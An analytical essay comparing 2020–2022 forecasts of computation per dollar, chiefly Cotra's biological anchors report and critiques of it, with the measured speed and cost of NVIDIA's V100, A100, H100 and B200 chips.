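# GPU price-performance forecasts of 2020–2022 compared with the A100, H100 and B200

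## How the cost of computation is measured

The price-performance of a computer chip is its speed divided by its price. Training a large artificial intelligence model consists mostly of arithmetic, which developers pay for by renting or buying chips. Multiplying a training budget by the computation that one dollar buys gives the total computation the developer can afford. Between 2020 and 2022, several forecasters used this relation to estimate when very large training runs would become affordable. The best known of them, Ajeya Cotra, published the biological anchors report in 2020, which needed a price of computation for every year to 2100. Like most forecasters of the time, she assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double every two to three years.

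NVIDIA, the American company whose chips train most large models, has since released several new generations, so the assumption can now be checked against real chips. The comparison takes some care because "computation per dollar" can refer to several quantities, which can differ by a factor of four or five for the same chip.

### Operations, speed and number formats

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measures the amount of work, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second. Some papers state training computation in petaflop/s-days, a unit also explained in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on forecasting computation. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations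 per second, or 8.64e19 FLOP (8.64 × 10^19).

Developers do most of this work on graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which, like training a neural network, requires many small calculations that do not depend on one another.

A GPU's speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits encode each number. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps about seven significant decimal digits, while FP16 uses 16 and keeps about three. BF16 also uses 16 bits but assigns more of them to the exponent, so it covers the range of FP32 with less precision than FP16. FP8 uses 8 bits and FP4 uses 4. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and load faster from memory, so a chip completes more operations per second in a shorter format. *NVIDIA Raises Performance Bar with Volta GPU* (Feldman, 2017) lists 15 TFLOP/s in FP32 for NVIDIA's V100 chip. NVIDIA (2017) advertised 120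 TFLOP/s for deep learning on the same chip, which has special circuits that multiply blocks of FP16 numbers. NVIDIA's later data sheets list 125 TFLOP/s for the server version.

Anyone who divides the V100's speed by its price must first choose between about 15 teraFLOP/s in FP32 and 125 teraFLOP/s on its FP16 tensor cores. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses FP32 for its long-run series and warns that modern training, which mostly runs in shorter formats, may be faster than the chart suggests. From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's chips can also skip part of the work when half the values in a block are zeros in a fixed pattern. NVIDIA presented this as a doubling of performance, and the doubled figure is called the sparse speed. Ordinary training works with full blocks of numbers, so the right figure for it is the dense speed, which excludes this doubling.

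Even the dense figure is an upper limit, because it is the speed when every arithmetic unit works in every cycle. In a real training run, the units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Cotra assumed about one-third, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, and Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) assumed 35%. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's numbers with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament, reports that Cotra later put the achievable share at around 50%.

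### The chips and their dates

Cotra's reference chip was the V100 (Volta), which NVIDIA announced on 10 May 2017. Feldman (2017), in *NVIDIA Releases First V100 GPUs into the Wild*, reported that researchers received the first units in July and that wider supply was expected that quarter. The A100 (Ampere) was already in full production and shipping when NVIDIA (2020) announced it on 14 May 2020. NVIDIA (2022) announced the H100 (Hopper) on 22 March 2022, and the first systems were due in October, according to Smith (2022) in *NVIDIA: H100 Hopper Accelerator Now in Full Production*. The B200 (Blackwell), which combines two large pieces of silicon into one GPU, was announced in March 2024 and shipped in volume from around the turn of 2025. The GB200, announced and shipped at the same times, joins two Blackwell GPUs to one of NVIDIA's Grace central processors. The GB300 has the same layout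 but uses an improved GPU, Blackwell Ultra; NVIDIA announced it in March 2025 and shipped it in volume in the second half of that year.

The calculated rate of improvement depends on which dates are used. The A100 and H100 were announced 22 months apart but first shipped about 29 months apart, so the rate is roughly 30% higher when measured by announcement dates. Product names can also be ambiguous, since "a GB200" may mean the whole unit or one of the two GPUs inside it.

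### Renting and buying

A developer who rents a chip by the hour gets:

FLOP per dollar = peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ hourly price

where 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For a developer who buys, the cost spreads over the chip's working life:

FLOP per dollar = peak speed × utilisation × working life in seconds ÷ (chip price + its share of server, network and power)

A 125 TFLOP/s V100 running at one-third utilisation performs about 41.7 trillion operations per second, or 1.5e17 per hour. If it rents for $1 an hour, one dollar buys 1.5e17 FLOP. At this rate, a petaflop/s-day costs $576 and occupies one V100 for 24 days.

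The cost of computation can also be calculated from the V100's purchase price. In 2017 NVIDIA took orders for the DGX-1, a server with eight V100s, at $149,000 (BigDATAwire, 2017), or about $18,600 per chip including its share of the server. Epoch AI assumes that developers replace hardware after two years, or 63 million seconds. In that time the chip performs about 2.6e21 operations, which gives 1.4e17 FLOP per dollar, close to the rental figure. If the owner keeps the server for four years, the figure doubles to 2.8e17.

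Both formulas include peak speed and utilisation, which cancel in a comparison, so the results differ only because of the cost per chip-hour. Owning the DGX-1 works out at $1.06 per chip-hour over two years and 53 cents over four. The table leaves out electricity, which adds little. BigDATAwire gives 1,500 watts for a smaller machine with four V100s, which comes to less than 4 cents per chip-hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

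| One V100, one-third utilisation | Cost per hour | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Rented at $2.50 | $2.50 | 0.6e17 |
| Bought in a DGX-1, used for two years | $1.06 | 1.4e17 |
| Rented at $1 | $1.00 | 1.5e17 |
| Bought as a bare chip for $10,000, used for two years | $0.57 | 2.6e17 |
| Bought in a DGX-1, used for four years | $0.53 | 2.8e17 |

The $2.50 rent and the $10,000 price are rough figures from *When we pay for AI cloud compute, what are we really paying for?*, which gives the average rent of a V100 as $2 to $3 an hour. The bare-chip row makes buying look cheaper than it is, because it leaves out the server that the chip needs to run. All the purchase rows also assume that the chip is in use around the clock. A chip that is idle for a third of its life does a third less computation. Utilisation, as used above, does not account for this, because it covers only the hours when a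 training run is under way.

Rental prices cover hardware, energy and upkeep. They also include the cloud company's profit, so Epoch AI treats them, especially "on-demand" rates, as an upper bound on the cost of training. Large customers often negotiate lower prices. Hadshar cites Cotra's later estimate that big companies pay a third to a half of the rates used in Cotra's 2020 forecast. That discount would bring the first row of the table close to the third.

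That discount does not always apply, though. According to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Google is reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month in 2026 for 110,000 GB200 and GB300 GPUs. That is about $11 per GPU-hour, roughly twice the spot price, which is the rate for chips rented at short notice without a long contract. Spot rental suits small jobs, but a leading laboratory needs security for its models and thousands of chips in one place, and it pays extra for both. Rental prices are therefore hard to interpret without knowing who was renting and on what terms.

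Many published trends instead report price-performance in FLOP/s per dollar, which is peak speed divided by purchase price and leaves out utilisation, working life and running costs. In a study of 470 GPUs, Epoch AI compares its price-performance trend with Cotra's trend in FLOP per dollar and notes that the two measures differ. They grow at the same rate as long as utilisation, working life and the ratio of other costs to the chip price stay constant. If developers learn to keep their chips busier, FLOP per dollar rises faster than price-performance.

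### Doubling times and inflation

Forecasters usually state progress as a doubling time. If a quantity doubles every T years, it grows each year by a factor of 2^(1/T), which gives these equivalents:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 41% | 5.7 times | 1,024 times |
| 2.5 years | 32% | 4 times | 256 times |
| 3 years | 26% | 3.2 times | 102 times |

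Epoch AI also states growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. A doubling time of 2.5 years equals 0.12 orders of magnitude per year, or a tenfold gain every 8.3 years.

Adjusting for inflation matters more than usual for this period because the US consumer price index rose 24%, from an average of about 259 in 2020 to about 322 in 2025. A chip that rented for $2 an hour in 2025 cost about $1.61 an hour in 2020 dollars, so its FLOP per dollar is 24% higher in constant 2020 dollars than in nominal (unadjusted) dollars.

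Spread over five years, the difference is about 4.5% a year, which is enough to change a doubling time. Price-performance that doubles every 2.5 years in constant dollars doubles about every three years in nominal dollars, and a nominal doubling time of 2.5 years becomes about 2.2 years after adjusting for inflation. Neighbouring rows of the table above are also half a year apart, so failing to adjust prices can by itself make a forecast look right or wrong by a whole row.

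No index tracks the price of AI goods specifically. Our World in Data debated the problem and chose the consumer price index because it shows what else the same money could have bought. That seems the right choice for a forecast about affordability, which concerns how much else a company or country gives up for a training run.

### Level and rate

A simple forecast of computation per dollar consists of a starting value, say for 2020, and a doubling time. Either can be wrong even if the other is right.

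An error in the forecast level of computation per dollar multiplies every year's figure by the same factor. If real training runs reach one-half of peak speed where the forecaster assumed one-third, computation per dollar is 1.5 times the forecast. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, that puts the forecast about a year and a half behind. A tenfold underestimate puts it 8.3 years behind, even if the forecast growth rate is correct.

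Errors in the rate start small and compound. If a forecaster assumes that price-performance doubles every 2.5 years and it actually doubles every three, the forecast is 26% too high after five years, which is less than the gap between two plausible rental prices for the same chip. After 20 years, the forecast is 2.5 times the true value. Over a period as short as 2020 to 2025, a large miss is therefore more likely to come from an error in the starting value, though much of the later discussion concerns the rate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, compares Cotra's assumptions with later data as yearly multiples and finds her close on the price of computation. This comparison tests only the rate, so the result would be the same if her starting value had been ten times too low.

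Inconsistent measurement can turn an error in the level of price-performance into an error in its growth rate. Suppose an analyst prices the V100 by on-demand rental for 2020, at 0.6e17 FLOP per dollar, and by a four-year purchase for 2025, at 2.8e17. The figures would show a 4.7-fold gain in five years, a doubling time of about 2.2 years, even though the chip has not changed. The two errors can also cancel for a while. If a forecast starts 44% too low and doubles every two years, while actual price-performance doubles every three, the forecast will be correct after five years and too high from then on.

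## What forecasters assumed between 2020 and 2022

Cotra's biological anchors report estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI able to speed up world economic growth about tenfold, and forecasts when a developer could afford that much. The date depends on how much developers are willing to spend, how much algorithmic improvements reduce the computation required, and how much computation a dollar buys. To forecast computation per dollar, Cotra had to choose a starting level, a growth rate and a ceiling.

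### Cotra's level, rate and ceiling

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020, a rounded and slightly cautious figure for a V100 rented at about $1 an hour. She assumed that this figure would double every 2.5 years, reaching 4e17 in 2025, and approach a ceiling of 1e24 later in the century.

Cotra used a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and flattens as it nears its limit, in this case 1e24. The limit has made no difference to the forecast so far, since 4e17 is less than a millionth of it. If the doubling time stayed at 2.5 years, the forecast would reach 1e24 in about 2078. *Transformative AI and Compute* puts the total gain at six orders of magnitude by 2100, half as many as computing achieved between the 1960s and the 2020s.

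The rate was a compromise between the trends in two periods. Until the mid-2000s, computation per dollar had roughly followed Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Cotra put the doubling time for computation per dollar in that period at one to two years. Between about 2008 and 2018, the doubling time lengthened to three or four years. In passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra wrote that the recent trend was probably more informative and fairly likely to reflect diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of hardware, so she did not think ten years of slower progress should determine the rate for a period several times as long. A technical adviser had also told her that the A100 improved on the V100 by enough to suggest a doubling time of 2 to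 2.5 years.

The A100 therefore influenced the rate but not the level, which stayed tied to the older V100 until Cotra raised her 2025 figure to 3.8e18 in 2022. The timing helps to explain this. Cotra said in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, that she had written most of it before July, when the A100 was less than two months old, and that many inputs were still in flux.

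She trusted the hardware numbers less than almost anything else in the report. Other estimates had wider uncertainty, but she considered this forecast "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", because better information was easy to get. She understood that people in the semiconductor industry regularly wrote detailed forecasts like this one, but she had not read them or interviewed a hardware expert. She considered her forecast most reliable until about 2040.

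### The sketch of a 144-fold gain

Cotra also sketched where the improvements might come from. Her sketch, which *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises, multiplies several gains over about 20 years:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips that spend less on moving data | 3 |
| 8-bit arithmetic in place of 16-bit | 2 |
| Makers spread development costs over a longer period | 2 |
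| Buyers spread the purchase price over a longer period | 2 |
| Larger scale, more specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 |
| All together | 144 |

Transistors contribute only a factor of 3, which on its own would mean a doubling time of almost 13 years. Designing chips for deep learning contributes a factor of 6, from the second and third rows. Cotra wrote that moving data between memory and the arithmetic units accounted for about 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU, and that chips with memory closer to those units could cut the total cost to about a third. That seems a little generous, because if data movement takes 80% of the cost and designers reduce it until it costs no more than the arithmetic, 40% of the original cost remains, a gain of 2.5 rather than 3.

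The next two factors depend on progress slowing down. A maker that replaces its designs less often can spread the cost of developing each one over more sales, and a buyer whose chip takes longer to become obsolete gets more computation from the same purchase. *Transformative AI and Compute* predicts that hardware "will first get better and then get cheaper". These savings would matter little for 2020 to 2025 unless chip development stalled early.

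A 144-fold gain over 20 years is a doubling time of 2.8 years, slightly slower than the forecast's 2.5 years, which would give a 256-fold gain. The gains could come unevenly, though. Cotra expected the factor of 6 from deep-learning chips within five to ten years. If it had all come within five, it alone would have exceeded the fourfold gain she forecast for 2025. The sketch was therefore compatible with faster early progress than the forecast's constant rate implied.

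The sketch also accounts for only a small part of the growth forecast to 2100. Multiplying 1e17 by 144 gives 1.4e19, and the ceiling is about 70,000 times higher. To reach it, Cotra relied on "unknown unknowns" in silicon chips and on new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing and, more distantly, three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing. She said she would bet on computation per dollar eventually passing the plateau the sketch implied, perhaps by several orders of magnitude.

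### Earlier trends

The published trends that Cotra could draw on gave very different rates. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI, tracked the lowest available price of FP32 speed. Its *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) reported that this price fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years, so the speed a dollar could buy doubled every 3 to 4.8 years. Over the preceding quarter of a century, the price had fallen tenfold every four years, a doubling time of 1.2 years. The group found no particular sign of slowing between 2011 and 2017.

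Other data put the slowdown later or did not show it at all. AI Impacts also reviewed a series by Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), who counted instructions per second instead of floating-point operations. Their figures rise tenfold about every five years from 1940 and every four years from 2000 to 2014. Coyle and Hampton (2023) included new types of chip and cloud computing in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, and found that the fall in cost began to slow only in the mid-2010s. Cotra's slow decade from 2008 to 2018 therefore depends partly on which hardware one counts.

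The number format mattered even more. According to Epoch AI's summary, Asya Bergal's 2019 study of GPUs found that price-performance doubled every 4.4 years in FP32, every 3.0 years in FP16, and every 1.8 years for FP16 "fused" operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Over 20 years, these rates compound to gains of 23, 102 and about 2,200 times. The fused figure is the most relevant to training, because the V100's special circuits for deep learning work this way. But it is uncertain, because Bergal tracked only record-setting chips, which left nine data points, and Epoch AI considered that too few.

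Other estimates were faster. In 2018, Median Group, another research organisation, estimated a doubling time of 1.5 years for FP32, but Epoch AI found problems in that work, which Median Group later corrected. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, spoke of a 25-fold improvement every five years, which journalists called Huang's law. That is a doubling time of 1.1 years, but it measures speed without accounting for price.

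### Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs

In its 2022 study, Epoch AI set out to replace these estimates with one based on a larger dataset. It merged Median Group's data on 223 GPUs with data on 413 GPUs from *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019). After removing duplicates and near-identical versions of the same product, it had 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, released between 2006 and 2021. It left out older GPUs because they predated the tools for general computing on GPUs and because it could not check their speeds against data sheets.

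Epoch AI then fitted a steady growth rate to FP32 speed per dollar of purchase price, for all the chips and for narrower groups, and made a separate estimate for FP16:

| Group | Chips | Doubling time of price-performance (95% interval) | Doubling time of speed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 years (2.24–2.72) | 2.31 years |
| Best price-performance in each month, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 years (2.54–3.52) | 2.69 years |
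| GPUs used in machine learning, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 years (1.54–3.13) | 2.00 years |
| GPUs with FP16 figures | 91 | 2.30 years (1.69–3.62) | 2.91 years |

AI Impacts also followed the cheapest computation on sale, so its estimate is best compared with Epoch AI's result for the best chips. That result, a doubling time of 2.95 years, means a tenfold gain in 9.8 years, just below AI Impacts' range of 10 to 16 years. Some of the apparent disagreement between the two therefore comes from comparing typical GPUs with the best available, which Epoch AI found improved significantly more slowly.

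For the machine learning group, Epoch AI searched 75 papers on milestone models and identified 42 types of GPU, 26 of which were in its dataset. Price-performance improved fastest in this group, but Epoch AI did not conclude that AI hardware was improving faster. Laboratories had more money over time and bought better chips, which would produce the same pattern. The interval also includes Cotra's 2.5 years and the 2.95 years for the best chips. Epoch AI settled on about 2.5 years and judged anything below two years or above three implausible for the previous 15 years. It presented this as a historical trend and made no forecast from it.

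The closeness of Epoch AI's 2.46 years to Cotra's 2.5 is weaker support for her rate than it appears. Epoch AI measured FP32 speed against the price of a chip, while Cotra forecast useful computation for machine learning and expected some of the gains to come from shorter number formats. Epoch AI's FP16 estimate is closer to what she forecast. It did not differ significantly from the FP32 result, but its interval of 1.69 to 3.62 years is wide enough to include both of Bergal's figures, 1.8 and 3.0 years, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

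The dataset also mixes gaming cards with the expensive chips that laboratories use for large models. Across all 470 GPUs, speed grew only slightly faster than speed per dollar, so the typical price rose by about 2% a year. By contrast, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that launch prices for NVIDIA's top datacentre chips rose by 22.7% a year between 2007 and 2025. A change of that size in one part of the market can easily be hidden in a trend for the whole market.

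One reason for rising prices was already visible in 2019. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* reported that GPUs were using ever larger pieces of silicon, which cost more to make because a greater share of them have defects. The paper recommended joining several pieces in one package, much as NVIDIA later did with the B200.

### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, thought a 2.5-year halving time for the price of computation was too optimistic for a forecast spanning half a century. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, he expected the price to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approached physical limits. He gave about a 20% chance that progress would speed up robustly over the next 20 years and keep that pace for another 30, and so roughly an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones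 were too optimistic.

Barnett relied on Median Group's data for the previous ten years, in which the price halved about every 3.5 years, and on a similar slowdown among the world's fastest supercomputers. He attributed the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, in which smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so each new generation of processors could run faster without overheating. He considered the long history of faster growth weak evidence for Cotra's more optimistic view, and the improvement from the V100 to the A100 even weaker evidence. He also predicted that newer data would show a still slower trend because of the GPU shortage at the time. Epoch AI's figure of 2.46 years did not support this prediction, although it averages over 15 years and could hide a slowdown near the end.

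Barnett also criticized Cotra for using single numbers for hardware, spending and algorithms, which left uncertainty about them out of her final probabilities. A range of growth rates would have spread the results out more. Cotra did test a more cautious case, with a doubling time of 3.5 years and a ceiling only four orders of magnitude above the level at the time. Together with other conservative inputs, it moved the median date for transformative AI to about 2100.

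The disagreement is mostly about the long run. Doubling times of 2.5 and 3.5 years give forecasts that differ by a factor of 1.5 after five years and about 50 after 50 years. Chips from the first half of the 2020s provide some evidence about who was right over the short run, but even if they clearly supported Cotra, most of Barnett's case would be unaffected.

A reader of Barnett's post raised a point that matters more for the near term. The reader argued that Cotra needed the price of computation for large AI training runs, which could fall faster than the price of computation in general because of specialised chips, better networking and shorter number formats. The reader expected this advantage to last perhaps ten years, because a chip can only specialise so far. This seems to me to describe the disagreement correctly, since Barnett extrapolated from general computing, while Cotra had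 explicitly added a factor of 6 for deep learning.

Another reader noted that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes around 25 years to double. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's chips, spent $17 billion on a factory that opened in 2020. If both trends continued, a single generation of factories would cost as much as the world's entire output by about 2080, close to when Cotra's forecast reaches its ceiling. A third reader answered that each factory also produces more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. That holds only while the market can absorb the output and someone can finance the next factory.

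### Physical limits

Marius Hobbhahn, who worked on the study of 470 GPUs, came to share Barnett's doubts about the long run. Some people had told him that a doubling time of 2.5 years was too conservative, but after studying the question he thought it was probably too optimistic over several decades. He still considered a doubling time of two years or less possible if specialised chips or other breakthroughs brought large enough gains.

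His reasons appear in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 model of how fast GPUs can become before their transistors stop shrinking. One part of the model relates a GPU's speed to its features, and the other projects those features forward until a transistor is about the size of a single silicon atom. In data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, transistor size and the number of processing cores accounted for almost all the progress. The model projects that as both reach their limits, speed will level off between 2027 and 2035 at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s in FP32, about 7 to 70 times the speed of a V100.

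The model's measure of transistor size is weak because Hobbhahn used manufacturers' names for their production processes, such as "5 nm", which no longer match any physical dimension. One reader suggested counting transistors per unit of area instead. There is also some disagreement about what drives progress, as *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* had named clock frequency as the most important factor.

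Even if the limit is correct, it is narrower than Cotra's forecast because it applies only to FP32 speed, and gains from shorter formats would be additional. Hobbhahn had also wanted to forecast price-performance, but found prices too hard to predict. Chips can still get cheaper after they stop getting faster, as Cotra's sketch assumed they would. Hobbhahn did not expect progress to stop altogether, since once transistors stopped shrinking, engineers would have more reason to try designs that had not been worth the expense before.

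### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, collecting forecasts from people with no stake in Cotra's model. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had a strong record in earlier forecasting competitions, and 89 experts on existential risk or related subjects. Question 47 asked participants to forecast the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of one GFLOPS (a billion operations per second) on a widely used processor by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, using the chip's retail price at release. Just over 30 superforecasters answered each question relevant to Cotra's model.

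Hadshar converted the superforecasters' median for 2024 into 7e17 FLOP per dollar, which requires an assumption about the chip's working life. Their uncertainty ranged from 3.6e17 to 1.5e18. Their medians for 2024 to 2050 imply a doubling time of 4.1 years, with a range of 2.6 to 7.5 years. Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years was slightly shorter than even their most optimistic case.

Their forecast assumed slower growth in price-performance than Cotra's, but from a higher level. It put 2024 well above the 4e17 that Cotra had originally given for 2025. At the two assumed rates, Cotra's forecast overtakes theirs in about 2032 and is seven times higher by 2050.

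Different definitions explain part of the gap in the rates. Hadshar notes that Cotra included gains specific to machine learning, such as shorter number formats and more efficient data movement, which were not relevant to the tournament question. Without the factor of 6 for those gains, Cotra's sketch gives a 24-fold improvement over 20 years, a doubling time of 4.4 years, which is close to the superforecasters' 4.1. For later decades, Hadshar attributes the difference mainly to disagreement about how likely new technologies such as optical computing were to lower prices.

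The participants worked in teams and wrote down their reasons. Those who expected slow progress mentioned the fading of Moore's law, and one team cited a 2021 industry roadmap on its remaining obstacles. Others feared a war over Taiwan, a weak world economy or shortages of materials. One team thought designers might turn from raw speed to better memory, as Apple had done with its M1 and M2 chips, and another thought demand for ever more efficient chips might be low. Those who were more optimistic expected prices to recover from the pandemic or growth to return to its older pace. One team extended a trend of tenfold improvement per decade, which is a doubling every three years.

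The 2024 figure may not deserve much weight. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that left out dedicated AI hardware such as the H100, which NVIDIA had announced before the tournament began. Some of them predicted future prices worse than those already available. Another team complained of few forecasters and weak arguments. If participants extrapolated their 2050 figures from the same faulty starting point, the mistake would lower both figures but leave the implied rate roughly unchanged. In that case, the rate is more useful than the figures themselves, though it isn't fully independent of Cotra's report, which some teams had read and cited.

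When Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The main causes of the delay were slower growth in spending, which contributed most, and a slower fall in the price of computation.

### The forecasts side by side

The table lists the forecasts and the main trends behind them. Only Cotra and the tournament gave both a level and a rate, and their levels are not directly comparable because they priced computation differently.

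| Forecast or trend | Level | Doubling time | Price basis | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 1e17 FLOP per dollar in 2020; 4e17 in 2025 | 2.5 years | V100 rental at about $1 an hour, one-third utilisation | 16-bit at the start, with a later gain from 8-bit |
| Barnett | None given | 3 to 4 years, or slower | General price of computation | None specified |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 7e17 FLOP per dollar at the end of 2024 | 4.1 years (2024–2050) | Retail price at release, in 2021 dollars | Gains from shorter formats not included |
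| *Predicting GPU Performance*, 2022 | Limit of 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s per chip, between 2027 and 2035 | None given | No price | FP32 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 (trend) | None given | 3 to 4.8 years | Cheapest hardware on sale | FP32 |
| Bergal, 2019 (trend) | None given | 4.4, 3.0 and 1.8 years | Hardware price | FP32, FP16 and fused FP16 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 (trend) | None given | 2.46 years for all GPUs; 2.95 for the best; 2.07 for machine learning | Purchase price | FP32 |

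## How much faster each chip generation became

The B200 has 18 times the peak 16-bit speed of the V100, Cotra's reference chip. The two shipped about seven and a half years apart, so peak speed doubled every 1.8 years on average. Cotra assumed a doubling every 2.5 years for computation per dollar, which also depends on chip prices. The table gives the specifications of the versions NVIDIA builds for large servers.

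| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shipments | July 2017 | May 2020 | October 2022 | Around January 2025 |
| Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| FP32 speed (TFLOP/s) | About 15 | 19.5 | 67 | 75 |
| Transistors (billion) | 21.1 | 54.2 | 80 | 208 |
| Dies (pieces of silicon) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| TSMC manufacturing process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 4N | 4NP |
| Maximum rated power | 300 W | 400 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
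| Memory at launch | 16 GB | 40 GB | 80 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.35 | 7.7 |

NVIDIA (2022) published the A100 figures with early estimates for the H100, including a speed of 1,000 TFLOP/s. The final H100 datasheet implies 989 TFLOP/s. The B200 figures come from NVIDIA (2026), a datasheet for the Blackwell family. It also covers the GB200, whose GPUs run at up to 1,200 W and reach 2,500 TFLOP/s.

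### The gain at each step

| | V100 to A100 | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 | V100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed | 2.5 times | 3.2 times | 2.3 times | 18 times |
| Doubling time, by first shipments | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 1.8 years |
| Doubling time, by announcement | 2.3 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |
| FP32 speed | 1.3 times | 3.4 times | 1.1 times | 5 times |
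| Transistors | 2.6 times | 1.5 times | 2.6 times | 9.9 times |
| Power | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | 3.3 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 2.3 times | 8.6 times |

The step from the V100 to the A100 was the slowest of the three, mainly because almost three years separated the two chips. It was also the only step Cotra could see in 2020. Her technical adviser's estimate of 2 to 2.5 years, based on the A100, is close to the doubling time of peak speed for that step alone. The next two generations came sooner, and the H100 also brought a larger gain.

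The B200 is 7.2 times as fast as the A100, a gain made in about 4.6 years. At Cotra's rate of doubling every 2.5 years, computation per dollar would grow to 3.6 times its starting level over the same period. At equal utilisation, an hour on a B200 could therefore cost twice as much as an hour on an A100 did in 2020 and still match that rate.

Dense 16-bit speed then did not increase for a year. NVIDIA lists the same 16-bit speed for its eight-GPU B300 and B200 boards, although the B300 has about 50% more memory. NVIDIA's preliminary figure for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is 4,000 TFLOP/s, 1.8 times the speed of the B200.

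### Where the gains came from

A chip can become faster because it has more transistors, gets more useful work from each one, or runs at a higher clock speed, which takes more power. NVIDIA relied on a different mix of these in each generation.

Most of the A100's gain came from the manufacturing process. TSMC's move from 12 nm to 7 nm let NVIDIA put 2.6 times as many transistors on a die of almost the same size, and speed rose by nearly the same factor. NVIDIA also enlarged the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply blocks of numbers. A tensor core in the V100 performs 64 multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle, while one in the A100 performs 256. The A100 has 432 tensor cores, against 640 in the V100, so the total per cycle rose by a factor of 2.7. A slightly lower clock speed reduced the overall gain to a factor of 2.5.

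The H100 has only 48% more transistors than the A100 but is 3.2 times as fast. NVIDIA splits the gain into three factors, which multiply to 3.2. The chip has 22% more processing blocks (132 instead of 108), the tensor cores in each block do twice as much per cycle, and the clock runs about 1.3 times as fast. Enlarging a tensor core is an efficient way to add speed because a larger core uses each number it loads in more multiplications, so it spends less energy fetching data.

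The higher clock speed was a less efficient source of speed. The H100 in the table draws up to 700 W, while a version NVIDIA sells on a standard expansion card draws at most 350 W and is 76% as fast. Doubling the power therefore gives about 31% more speed, and some of that comes from extra processing blocks. Similarly, the GB200's Blackwell GPUs use 20% more power than the B200 for 11% more speed.

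The B200's gain came mostly from the second die. H100 dies were already close to the largest size that chip-printing equipment can make, so NVIDIA put two dies of about that size in one package. According to NVIDIA, a 10 TB/s link joins them, and software treats the pair as a single GPU. Each die has 30% more transistors than an H100 but contributes 1,125 TFLOP/s, only 14% more. The B200 uses TSMC's 4NP process, a refinement of the 4N process used for the H100, so NVIDIA could not count on another large increase in transistor density.

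These sources of speed affect cost very differently. A second die roughly doubles the silicon in each GPU, so in this respect a B200 is more like two chips than one better chip. The buyer still saves some money, because two dies in one package need fewer servers and cables than two separate GPUs. Denser transistors also save money, but TSMC keeps part of the saving by charging more for wafers made on newer processes. Larger tensor cores are probably the cheapest source of speed, because they take up only part of a die that NVIDIA pays for anyway.

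A chip that draws more power costs more in electricity and needs more cooling and larger power supplies. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* puts the chip's total draw at about 1.7 kW including supporting equipment, compared with its 1,000 W rating. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 17 cents an hour, several times the figure for a V100 but still a small part of the cost of running the chip.

### Sparse speeds and FP32 comparisons

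The H100 and Blackwell datasheets list 16-bit speeds only with sparsity. The H100's listed speed is 1,979 TFLOP/s, and according to a footnote, its dense speed (without sparsity) is half that. The B200's listed speed is 4.5 petaFLOP/s, with a similar footnote. Comparing the H100's listed speed with the A100's dense speed of 312 TFLOP/s gives a gain of 6.3 times, whereas comparing their dense speeds gives 3.2 times.

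If both figures are sparse, both are doubled and the ratio between the chips stays the same. The V100, however, has no sparse mode. Comparing its 125 TFLOP/s with the B200's sparse speed gives a 36-fold gain and a doubling time of about 1.5 years, compared with 1.8 years using dense figures for both.

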